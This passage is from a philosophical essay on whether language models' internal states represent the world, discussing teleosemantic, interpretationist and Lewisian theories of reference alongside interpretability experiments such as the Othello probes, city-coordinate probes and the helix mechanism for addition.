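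Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects on different grounds, finding it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" like fine-tuning should determine whether models have content, when pretraining is what made them impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since some very simple organisms have states with content. The reply is correct, and fine-tuning is also less marginal than it was. In a Brains Blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that it has become increasingly central to what models can do.

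Their view depends on history, so it has the same consequence for networks as for Swampman. If an untrained network started by chance with the same weights as a fully trained one, it would produce the same answers but represent nothing. A second network that reached those weights through pretraining alone would have whatever content pretraining can supply, but would lack the content that the fully trained network got from feedback. On this account, nobody can tell what a model represents just by examining it.

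### Whether predicting words could be enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can sometimes supply the function. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences.

In the board game Othello, for example, players take turns placing discs on the 60 squares that are empty at the start, and only a few moves are legal at any point. If the penalty for a prediction is measured in bits, using logarithms to base 2, a network that had no information about the position and spread its probability evenly over the 60 squares would incur a penalty of log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. If eight moves were legal and equally likely, a network that tracked the board could reduce this to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Training that reduces the penalty therefore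 favours states that carry information about the board.

Grindrod replies that a network could learn to predict an elaborate artificial language just as well even if its words referred to nothing, so success at prediction doesn't require any connection with the world. That is true, but on a theory based on history, what a state represents depends on what explained success in the actual case. The patterns in a game transcript exist because of the rules of the game, while those in an uninterpreted language have some other source.

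Williams points out that pretraining favours the most likely continuation of a sentence, whether or not it is true. He therefore holds that the overall task of a purely pretrained model is to produce probable text, but he allows that representing the world could be a means to that end. For example, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, a model might start from the real locations of cities and then adjust its answer away from the truth.

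This seems right. The heart's function is to pump blood, even though pumping is a means of delivering oxygen. Likewise, a state inside a language model could have the function of tracking the world even if the model as a whole had only the function of predicting text. So it is too strong to say that next-word prediction could not give a state this function. The theory doesn't settle whether it has done so, which has to be determined case by case.

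Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can supply a standard of correctness. If the prompt pairs the names of several colours with their coordinates on a colour scale, the model has to find the coordinates for the next name, which depend on what the colour is like. This is the weakest of their arguments. The weights don't change while the model processes a prompt, so it isn't clear that anything has selected the resulting states for their success. They cite evidence that networks carry out something like learning within a single pass, but this shows only that such selection is possible.

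### Images and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither a camera nor a robot body is necessary to solve the problem, for the reasons above, and that neither is sufficient.

In SayCan, a robotic system from 2022, a language model breaks a request such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" into simple steps, and a separate controller carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the model's states have the same history they would have had without the robot, and attaching a body gives them no new content. In other systems, such as RT-2, developers further train the language model on recordings of robots carrying out tasks, so that it learns to produce the movements itself. The right movement depends on where things are, so this training can select for states that carry information about the objects the robot has to grasp.

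Their treatment of images is less convincing. CLIP, a network from 2021, learned to match photographs with captions. They doubt that it represents anything in the world, because its training rewarded only correct matches. But a state that responds to dogs would help CLIP match photographs of dogs with captions about dogs, just as keeping track of the board can help a model predict moves. The argument from pretraining should therefore apply to CLIP too, perhaps with more force, since a photograph has a more direct causal link to the dog than a sentence does.

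### Theories of thought and theories of language

Grindrod thinks this approach starts from the wrong theories. Teleosemantics was developed for mental states such as a frog's perception of a fly, whereas language models interest people because of what they do with words. He judges models by theories of language instead, because those theories explain what distinguishes an ordinary speaker from a parrot. He adds that a speaker relies on an existing system of meaningful words, and so doesn't have to create the link between a word and its object.

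Grindrod draws one theory from Gareth Evans's later work. A name belongs to a *naming practice*, a body of information that a community connects with the bearer of the name. *Producers* can recognise the bearer and add information from their own dealings with it. *Consumers* use the name by drawing on what producers have contributed. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too, since they can store and use the relevant information. For example, they can identify a person, a place and an organisation in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS".

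Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly to settle which of several people named Barbara they meant. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that what comes later in a conversation may settle who is meant instead. That would work in a long conversation, but not when a model's last output is an ambiguous answer.

The other theory Grindrod uses is Ruth Millikan's account of language, on which words survive because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. A word used on a particular occasion gets its meaning from this history of reuse, whatever is in the speaker's mind. Grindrod thinks a language model's output is part of such a history, unlike an ant's trail that looks like a word, because training made the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use the word.

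These are good reasons to separate the two questions, and they add to the case that a model's words can refer. But they don't show what the model's internal states represent. A state that helps a model produce the word "Birmingham" might carry information only about which words occur near "Birmingham", and the word could still refer to the city.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers often use a *probe* to find out what information an internal state carries. They record a model's activity while it processes many sentences, then train a much simpler program, the probe, to predict some property from that activity, such as whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity carries information about that property.

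A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. A doctor might work out a patient's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand doesn't use its bones to keep track of age. Millière and Buckner explain that researchers have to intervene on the model's activity to establish that it relies on the information. In one study they describe, researchers erased from a model's activity the information about whether a subject was singular or plural, and the model got worse at choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". The model's state here tracked a property of the text itself.

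The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property:

- *Information*: the activity carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- *Possible error*: the activity can misrepresent the property, and the model then goes wrong in a corresponding way.

These criteria turn a philosophical question into one researchers can test. But researchers have to decide what the task is, because an intervention can make performance worse only by some standard. Williams notes that Harding is content to stipulate the task. Williams would rather derive it from the model's training, since the same answer can succeed at one task and fail at another.

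His example is a model that gives "Warsaw" as the capital of Poland. Suppose the government moves the capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard the news. "Warsaw" is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people will write.

### The Othello experiments

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on about 20 million Othello games, which a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. The network received only lists of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3", with no board, no rules and no mention of black or white. After training, about 0.01 per cent of the moves it ranked highest were illegal.

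The researchers then trained probes to predict, from the network's activity, whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for probes on an untrained network. But these probes were small neural networks, so they might have computed the state of the board instead of reading it from the network's activity. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler, linear probe was enough if it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

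Li and colleagues also changed the network's activity so that, according to the probe, one disc had a different colour. They did this in 1,000 positions and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The states therefore meet the criterion of use. They also meet the criterion of possible error, because after the change the network predicted moves as if the board were in a position it wasn't in.

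A sceptic can say that the network was tracking the text. The list of moves completely determines the position, so a state that carries information about the board also carries information about some complicated property of the list. But some of the altered boards in the experiment were positions that no list of legal moves could produce, and the network's predictions fitted those boards too. Describing the state in terms of the board explains this result much more simply than describing it in terms of the list.

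But the world in this experiment is very small. A program generated the games, so there were no physical boards or discs, and the states track a position in an abstract game. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are special because they have fixed pieces and exact rules. They also accept that pretraining on ordinary text probably produces similar states only in limited domains.

### Places, dates and capitals

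Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for comparable states in Llama 2, a family of models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures and events, and trained linear probes to predict latitude, longitude or date from the models' internal activity. In the largest model, the probes explained about 90% of the variation in the locations of places around the world. An earlier study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues had found a modest but statistically significant match between the similarities among models' states for colour words and the similarities among the colours themselves.

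Williams warns against concluding that these states represent places or colours. Texts tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so the statistics of place names partly mirror geography. A state that tracked only those statistics would also match the map, but the match would be a side effect and would not explain how the model succeeds.

Some interventions have shown that models use such states. Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the activity of two models while they processed the name of a city. Pushing the activity away from the pattern that the probe linked with the city's true coordinates made the models much worse at naming the country, while pushing it closer helped only slightly. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that, when answering questions about capital cities, a model added a particular vector to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector after "China" tended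 to produce "Beijing", although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

Neither result settles whether the models use facts about the world or facts about words. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues altered only how closely the models' states for places match real geography, and didn't compare this with how closely they match the statistics of text. He proposes a way to make the comparison, which no one has yet tried. Writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's states to match the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the most common pairings, and see which change improves performance more. Performance would mean predicting text for a model with only pretraining, and answering accurately for one trained on feedback.

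In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant gives a different argument for a sceptical answer. He asks what a language model is a model *of*, in the way that a scientist's model is of a climate or an economy. He answers that it is a model of a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed, and not directly of the world. This may be true of the model as a whole but not of its parts. For example, the Othello network is a model of game transcripts, but some of its states track the board.

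### Whether good prediction brings a coherent map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network that predicts well has a consistent representation of what it predicts. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. The networks almost always produced legal turns and usually found a valid route to the destination.

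The researchers then applied two tests. If two different routes lead to the same junction, a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different junctions, it should allow some continuation after one that it doesn't allow after the other. None of the networks did well on both tests. The map the researchers reconstructed from a network's predictions included streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets.

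As a result, when the researchers forced a detour on just 1 per cent of turns, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds. A network trained on random journeys handled detours much better than one trained on the shortest routes, presumably because its training data covered more of the city. Similarly, a network trained on random Othello games represented the board coherently, while one trained on championship games did not.

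In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet, and worked out which law its answers followed. The law was not Newton's, and it changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

These results show that accurate prediction doesn't imply a correct and general model of the world, but they don't show that the networks represented nothing. Kepler described the planets' orbits without knowing the law of gravitation, and his descriptions were still about the planets. The taxi networks' states may have tracked some junctions correctly, since people who misjudge how two streets connect can still think about both streets. But a state that guides a network along familiar routes and fails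 after a detour is more likely to track patterns in the directions than places in the city.

### Tracing a model's intermediate steps

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic intervened on a much larger system, the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found internal features connected with Texas, although the word "Texas" wasn't in the prompt. When they replaced these with features connected with California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

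The experiment shows that the model took an intermediate step rather than connecting "Dallas" and "capital" directly with "Austin", and that the internal state wasn't tracking a word in the prompt. But it leaves Williams's question open, because Sacramento is California's capital and the two names also appear together in ordinary writing.

Another study from the same company, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, gives an unusually clear case of a state that tracks text. Gurnee and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, which vary in length, so it has to count the characters since the last break and compare the count with the line width. The researchers found states that tracked the count, and intervening on them affected where the model predicted a break. There is little doubt about what these states represent, because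 the task is about the text itself.

### The world, descriptions of it, or the text

The distance problem is the problem of saying which point in a causal chain a state is about. It is harder for language models than for animals because the chain is longer. In a model trained on text, the chain runs from a rabbit to someone's perception of it, then to what that person believed and wrote, and finally to tokens and an internal state. The state could be about the rabbit, about what people believe or say about rabbits, or about the word "rabbit".

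Karen Neander argued that a frog responds to light as a means of responding to things in the pond, so its perceptual states represent those things rather than the light. By the same principle, the states of a model with only pretraining would represent tokens rather than rabbits. Tokens are both the model's input and what it has to predict, so if it tracks rabbits at all, it does so as a means of dealing with tokens. Feedback that rewards true answers can reverse this, making tracking text a means of getting the facts right, provided that the judges' approval depends on the facts.

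Dretske's observation that many different inputs can lead to one thought also helps. Suppose the same state occurs when a model processes "rabbit", the French "lapin", a description that uses neither word, and a photograph. No particular word is then a good candidate for what the state is about. People's beliefs about rabbits remain a candidate, since all of these inputs reflect them too. To rule those beliefs out, researchers would need cases in which the beliefs differ from the facts and the state follows the facts. Such cases are hard to find when all of a model's information comes from people.

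Even if a state is about something in the world, it might not be about rabbits in particular. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a theory of representation as a scientific theory that should explain what a system does, so they regard traditional worries about determinate content as misguided. In their blog post they add that the contents of a model's states might be "alien" and fail to match human concepts. Their argument, if it succeeds, therefore shows that some states are about the world, but not that any state refers determinately to rabbits.

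### Acting through tools

A model that can use tools has another source of information. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses them to adapt how it acts. When a model requests a reading from a thermometer in Oslo, the reply arrives as text, but nobody had to form a belief about the temperature and write it down. If the air had been colder, the reply and the model's state would have been different. This is a much better causal link than the one between coconuts and the word "coconut". Not every tool provides such a link. A search engine, for example, mostly returns more of what people have written.

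With tools, a model can also make mistakes that don't depend on human opinion. Suppose a model reports that it has deleted a file, then lists the folder's contents and finds the file still there. The file's presence on the disk made the report false. A model with a camera might even do some of what Evans's producers do, recognising an object and adding new information about it, though Grindrod describes language models as only ever consumers.

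But a tool reading that arrives while a model is running doesn't by itself meet the history condition, for the same reason that SayCan's robot body didn't. The model's weights stay the same, so its states keep whatever functions they already had. But if developers train the model on the outcomes of its actions, states that carry information about files or temperatures can survive *because* they help the model succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask what has the content in such a system. It might be the network, a part of the system that makes plans, or the whole loop of actions and results. If an agent stores the temperature in a notes file and consults it an hour later, the file seems to be part of what represents the temperature.

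The distance problem remains, because the model's state might be about the thermometer's message rather than the air. If the thermometer sticks at 12°C and the model keeps reporting 12°C, its state is following the message. But if its training included faulty instruments and rewarded it for detecting them, the model might compare the reading with a second thermometer and a weather report, and reject the one that didn't fit. The temperature of the air would then explain the model's success across these cases better than any single message, since no one message would account for all of them.

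## Whether the structure of a whole system can select one interpretation

Inferentialists and causal theorists look for the particular connection that gives a word its referent. On a third view, a word refers to whatever it stands for in the best interpretation of the speaker, the one that makes the most sense of everything she says, does and thinks. Supporters have to explain what makes an interpretation the best and why there should be only one.

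### Radical interpretation and charity

In 1973 Davidson asked how we could understand a speaker if we began with no idea of what he believed or meant. He called this task *radical interpretation*. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what he believes and what the sentence means. Suppose Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining around him and rejects it when it isn't. The sentence seems to mean that it is raining, but it could mean that it is snowing if Kurt always mistakes rain for snow.

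Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, the interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right about the things around them, and so takes Kurt to be talking about rain. He thought this assumption was necessary because if we couldn't find someone largely consistent and correct by our own standards, we would have no reason to think they had any beliefs.

Lewis gave his own version of the problem in 1974. The interpreter starts from all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to "solve for the rest" (quoted in Chalmers 2025, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*), which means working out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Unlike Davidson's interpreter, who has only behaviour to go on, Lewis's also knows what is happening in Karl's brain. Lewis's version of charity allows for more error on Karl's part, since the interpreter attributes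 the beliefs that would be reasonable for someone with Karl's history, including the mistakes such a person would make.

Charity does not exclude a permutation, because a permutation leaves every sentence's truth value and every inference unchanged. It does favor plus over quus, since Jones's answer of 125 to 68 + 57 is right if "+" means plus and wrong if it means quus. But it can't exclude a version of quus that differs from plus only for numbers too long to read.

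Davidson was content with this result for reference. He thought that an interpreter needs the right truth conditions for whole sentences and assigns referents to words only to work these out, so any assignment that yields the right truth conditions will do.

### Natural properties

Lewis was dissatisfied with it, and in the 1980s he added a constraint. Some properties are more *natural* than others. Things that share a natural property resemble one another, and the laws of nature concern such properties. On his account, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. A more natural property is a more *eligible* referent. The best interpretation best balances fitting what speakers say with assigning eligible referents.

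On the permuted interpretation, "is an animal" applies to the replacements for animals, which might be a kettle, a cloud and half of a bridge. These have nothing in common except being replacements. The permuted interpretation fits Karl's words as well as the ordinary one does, but it is less eligible, because once "Flopsy" names the dog, the predicates have to change too, and they end up standing for unnatural properties. Lewis therefore doesn't have to claim that a rabbit is a better thing to name than a dog.

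Naturalness doesn't exclude every imaginable permutation. Suppose the universe has two halves that are exact duplicates, so that every object has a twin whose surroundings are just like its own. Let π swap each object with its twin. Then π maps the set of animals to itself. In the earlier notation, π(I(F)) = I(F) for every natural property F, and the same is true of relations such as chasing within each half. Only the referents of names change, so "Flopsy" now refers to a rabbit in the other half of the universe. Both interpretations are equally eligible, and the distant rabbit is excluded because it had nothing to do with how people here came to use the name. So naturalness can't fully replace a causal link.

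Eligibility can rule out a version of quus that differs from plus only for numbers too large for anyone to read, which causal links and training histories could not do. The extra clause in that function's definition makes it less eligible than plus, even though nobody will ever work out a sum on which the two differ.

Fit and eligibility can also conflict. If Smith always forgets to carry when she adds, the function "add each column and drop the carry" fits every answer she gives. Plus fits only her answers to problems whose last digits add up to less than ten, which are 55 per cent of two-digit problems if every pair of last digits is equally common. Plus is presumably the more natural function, but Lewis did not say how to weigh naturalness against fit. The case for plus is stronger if all of Smith's dispositions count, as Jackman proposed, and this is a good reason to interpret a whole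 person rather than one word at a time.

### The charge of stipulation

Lewis has to explain why reference should favour natural properties. We could define a rival relation, *reference\**, that works like reference except that it favours the permuted candidates. He then has to say why our word "refers" stands for reference and not for reference\*. If he answers that reference is the more natural relation, he is assuming the principle he needs to defend. He seems to have named the "metaphysical glue" that Putnam asked for without showing that it exists.

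Lewis can reply, as he did about causation, that if naturalness constrains reference, it does so whether or not anyone has a theory about it. That is correct, but it doesn't give a reason to think that naturalness constrains reference.

A better defence appeals to charity. To make sense of people, we have to attribute reasonable beliefs and desires to them, and these mostly concern fairly natural properties. Someone who has seen many green emeralds expects the next one to be green, not grue. Lewis also observed that we take people to want a long life, not a long life *unless they were born on a Monday*. We would find it hard to understand someone who had the stranger expectations and desires. On this defence, preferring natural properties is part of what it is to interpret someone.

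The defence works well against quus-like readings, which change what a speaker expects. It doesn't rule out a permutation that covers every possible situation, such as Putnam's with cats and cherries. Each sentence keeps its truth conditions under such a permutation, so the speaker expects and wants the same things on either interpretation. To exclude these permutations, Lewis has to apply the ranking directly to what words stand for, where the charge of stipulation is hardest to answer.

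The ranking is also uncertain. Nobody has defined "rabbit" in terms of mass and charge, and any such definition would be extremely long. "Undetached rabbit part" seems to need the same definition with something added. But if we define a rabbit as a connected series of rabbit stages, "rabbit stage" has the shorter definition.

### Solving for a model's attitudes

Lewis's problem was imaginary, because nobody knows all the physical facts about a person. But developers can record every weight and activation in a language model, and Chalmers proposes to solve a version of the problem for AI systems. An interpreter would use the computational facts about a system and relevant facts about its surroundings to work out its *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting something to be so.

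The practical aim is a "thought log". An entry for a chess program might record that the program has the goal of winning, gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square, and therefore has the goal of making that move. Chalmers points out that a list of active concepts would be much less useful. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system's goal might be to kill humans or not to kill them. To avoid the dispute about whether machines have minds, he allows for attitudes in a sense weak enough that even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

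The interpreter needs facts about a system's surroundings because of semantic externalism, the view that what a state is about can depend on the environment. An interpreter could not tell from a record of the system's weights whether its "water" states are about H₂O or XYZ. When the interpreter doesn't know the relevant facts, Chalmers suggests using a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

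The proposal also needs a theory of content, that is, an account of which computational facts give a system which attitudes. Chalmers acknowledges that no existing theory is close to complete. Most rely on two kinds of principle, one about the information a state carries and the other about how the system uses the state. He thinks that principles about information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy, and that principles about use work better for those concepts but often leave their content indeterminate.

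One of his examples shows why more data can't replace the theory. Researchers altered a model so that it continued "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Whether the model now believes that the tower is in Rome depends on how widely a system has to use a piece of information for it to count as a belief, and we could still disagree about that even if we knew every number in the network.

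If the theory of content is itself interpretationist, the interpreter has to find the assignment of attitudes that best fits the computational facts. When several assignments fit equally well, the interpreter has to use something like eligibility to choose between them.

### Translating between models without a dictionary

Perhaps this is rare, because the structure of a large system is so intricate that very few interpretations fit it. One piece of evidence comes from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector. Each model has its own coordinates, so two models usually give unrelated vectors for the same passage.

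Jha and colleagues trained a program to convert one model's vectors into another's without showing it any passage in both forms. It received the first model's vectors for a million passages and the second model's vectors for a million different ones. Training imposed three main requirements:

- The converted vectors should be hard to tell apart from the second model's real ones.
- Converting a vector there and back should return it to where it started.
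- The distances between passages should stay about the same.

The researchers then tested the program on new passages. For one pair of models, Granite and GTR, the converted vector was closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 others in 99 per cent of cases. Without conversion, the results were no better than chance. For another pair, removing the requirement about distances reduced the success rate from 91 per cent to about zero.

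Distances alone can identify a point, as triangles illustrate. The corners of an equilateral triangle can be matched with those of a copy in six ways that preserve the distances, but if the sides all have different lengths, only one matching works. The experiment suggests that the models' vectors are arranged more like the triangle with unequal sides, with few or no rearrangements that preserve the distances.

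The results were much weaker for some combinations of models. When the researchers converted vectors from five text models into vectors for CLIP, which was also trained on images, the success rate ranged from about zero to 35 per cent. On medical records, which were unlike the training passages, it ranged from 1 per cent to 100 per cent depending on the models. The method also assumes that both models process text in the same language.

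Even a perfect match between two models would not settle what their states refer to. Suppose we reinterpret both models with the same permutation, so that the states we had linked with rabbits now stand for dogs. The vectors are unchanged, so the models match as well as before. Likewise, a model trained on English would match one trained on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English\*, although the words in the two training texts have different meanings. If something else ties one system's states to rabbits, a translation could help us find the corresponding states in another system. But two systems can match in every respect without either being about anything in particular, just as someone who knows neither French nor Japanese can't learn what the words mean from a French–Japanese dictionary.

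### Learning an invented vocabulary

In *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (Cordella and Cappelli, 2026), the learner also finds out which situations prompt each word, as Quine's linguist does. The experiment uses a miniature world of 32 scenes. Each scene contains one to four objects, which are triangles or circles, red or blue, and fast or still. A language model, or a simple program standing in for one, acts as a native speaker of an invented language. For example, the word "zumu" applies when the objects are red and fast, and "tin" applies when their number is odd. The language has no word for shape.

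The learner is a fixed program that begins with 32 hypotheses about each word. Eight are simple, such as *red* or *an odd number*, and 24 combine two of these, such as *red and fast*. It discards any hypothesis that conflicts with what the speaker says. It then looks for scenes on which its remaining hypotheses disagree, records a prediction and asks the speaker. When the learner tested words on random scenes, it settled on at least one wrong translation in 12 of 50 runs. When it chose the scenes that best divided its hypotheses, and gave unsettled words a second round of tests, it settled on no wrong translations in 50 runs and translated an average of 4.7 of the six words correctly. Most runs used the stand-in program as the speaker, but ten with GPT-4o-mini gave the same results.

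Cordella and Cappelli also made a small version of Quine's problem. *Red and fast* and *red and triangular* differ on only eight of the 32 scenes. When the researchers removed those eight, no test could separate the two hypotheses. In nine of 50 runs the learner reported that "zumu" meant one or the other, and in the remaining 41 it left the word unresolved.

The experiment supports Davidson's confidence that evidence from many situations can eliminate a great many interpretations. But the learner succeeded partly because it considered so few. It noticed only whether the number of objects was odd or even, so it could distinguish sixteen kinds of scene. A word could sort these in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways, and the researchers gave the learner 32 to consider. This short list restricts the candidate meanings, as Lewis's eligibility ranking does, but it can also exclude the correct one. When the researchers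 added a word that applied to odd numbers of triangles and even numbers of circles, the learner never found its meaning in 30 runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggesting further hypotheses, it succeeded in 15.

Preferring simple candidates is therefore useful but fallible, at least when the interpreter's own vocabulary determines what counts as simple. Lewis would say that naturalness doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary, but an interpreter has to start from some vocabulary.

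Cordella and Cappelli claim to have captured only cases in which two hypotheses fit the same scenes. Their learner translates words that work like Quine's one-word sentence "Gavagai", which a speaker accepts or rejects for a scene as a whole. Its task doesn't include determining whether a word inside a sentence refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts. A permuted interpretation agrees with the ordinary one about every possible scene, so the learner could not choose a scene that would distinguish them.

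### Many algorithms for one network

Chalmers's interpreter starts from facts about which algorithm a network is running, and those facts may be no more determinate than facts about reference. To test whether a network runs a certain algorithm, researchers propose an *alignment*, which pairs each step of the algorithm with some part of the network's activity. They run the network on two inputs, then copy the activity paired with one step from the first run into the second. If the second run's output changes as the algorithm's output would, and this holds for many pairs of inputs, the test gives evidence that the network runs the algorithm. According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), whether a network implements an algorithm is "always relative to a specific alignment".

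Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if an alignment may be as complicated as we like, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that performs the task. The proof's most important further assumptions are that the network's activity at each layer preserves all the information about the input, and that for any given output, each layer has some pattern of activity that would produce it. If no information is lost, a complicated enough alignment can itself carry out the computation we were attributing to the network, by recovering the input from the activity, computing what the algorithm would do, and finding activity that leads to that result.

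Experiments showed that this happens in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Using complicated alignments, Sutter and colleagues found a perfect match between an algorithm for this task and language models with random weights, which could not do the task. The match did not hold for sentences containing names that they hadn't used to find the alignment. When they allowed only *linear* alignments, which can rotate the space of activity but not bend it, the match with one model improved roughly as the model learned the task.

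Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many explanations of one network without using complicated alignments. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A system could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking for "A without B" and "B without A" separately. They searched the whole network and found 85 parts that could do the task alone. Each part could be consistently interpreted as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. In a separate test, which started from two algorithms, they found 159 ways to align one or the other perfectly with the network. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

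Widening each hidden layer from two units to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. This offers some support for the idea that a system that does more can be interpreted in fewer ways. Méloux and colleagues note that they studied toy networks, and it isn't known how many interpretations would fit a large language model.

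These results resemble the permutation argument because both start with an interpretation that fits and make compensating adjustments to produce a rival. But these results concern which algorithm a network follows, while the permutation argument concerns what the network's states are about. Even if researchers settled exactly which steps the Othello network takes, a permutation could still reassign what its states stand for.

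Rival algorithms are also easier to exclude than permuted interpretations. The elaborate alignments that Sutter and colleagues found failed on new names, whereas a permuted interpretation fits any new sentence as well as the original does. Limiting alignments to linear ones resembles Lewis's preference for natural properties, and it has some independent support here because linear alignments followed what the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues say this doesn't give them a principled reason for the limit, since some networks seem to store information in more complicated ways.

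### How language models add

For one task, researchers have a fairly detailed account of the steps a language model takes, and the task happens to be Kripke's. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, which had answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of additions correctly for numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a kind of helix, which combines a position along a line with positions on several circles. For a number *a*, the helix is built from

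*a*, cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each circle works like a clock dial with T hours. To add two numbers, the model in effect turns each dial by the amount for the first number and then by the amount for the second. For 68 + 57 the dials give:

| Hours on the dial | 68 | 57 | After both turns | What this shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The answer is odd |
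| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 68 | 57 | 25 | It ends in 25 |

The position along the line distinguishes 125 from 25.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with one number changed, then replaced its activity for the changed number with the point on the helix for the original number. This restored most of the model's preference for the original answer. Removing the helix from the activity did about as much damage as removing all the activity for the number. They also fitted a helix to the numbers in a shuffled order, and that helix had no such effect. This excludes permuted interpretations in which the states stand for different numbers but the helix keeps its shape. It doesn't exclude an interpretation that also changes what counts as the next number and as the sum.

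A simpler account of addition, in which the model carries a one as we learn to at school, turned out to be misleading. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found activity in Llama 3.1-8B that seemed to represent the carried one. Changing it could turn the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 into 81, as if the one had not been carried. But when they removed that activity, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Their linear alignment had combined two unrelated directions in the activity, one that separates problems that need a carry from those that don't and another that shifts the answer by ten. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop isn't conclusive. But the result does show that an intervention can change a model's answer just as a theory predicts even if the model does not normally work that way.

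The helix account also has rivals. Some researchers have argued that models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, and others have found small networks that add with a different algorithm, known as "Pizza". But if the helix account is right, does it show that GPT-J computes plus and not quus?

The mechanism counts strongly against Kripke's original quus, because nothing in it treats numbers from 57 upwards differently. This is better evidence than a list of correct answers, since it explains why the model gives the answers it does. But the experiments on addition stopped at 99, and GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, so a function that agrees with plus up to 99 and departs from it later might describe this model quite well. The dials don't determine what happens with larger numbers either, because 68 and 168 have the same position on every dial.

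The mechanism also cannot show which answers are mistakes, and neither can a calculator's wiring. GPT-J got about 1,950 of the 10,000 problems wrong, and a complete account of the mechanism would explain those answers just as it would explain the correct ones. Lewis can say that plus is the more natural function, and a teleosemanticist can say that training favoured states that produced sums. An externalist can say that "+" in the model's prompt means plus because people use it that way, but then the standard for the model depends on whatever makes Jones mean plus.
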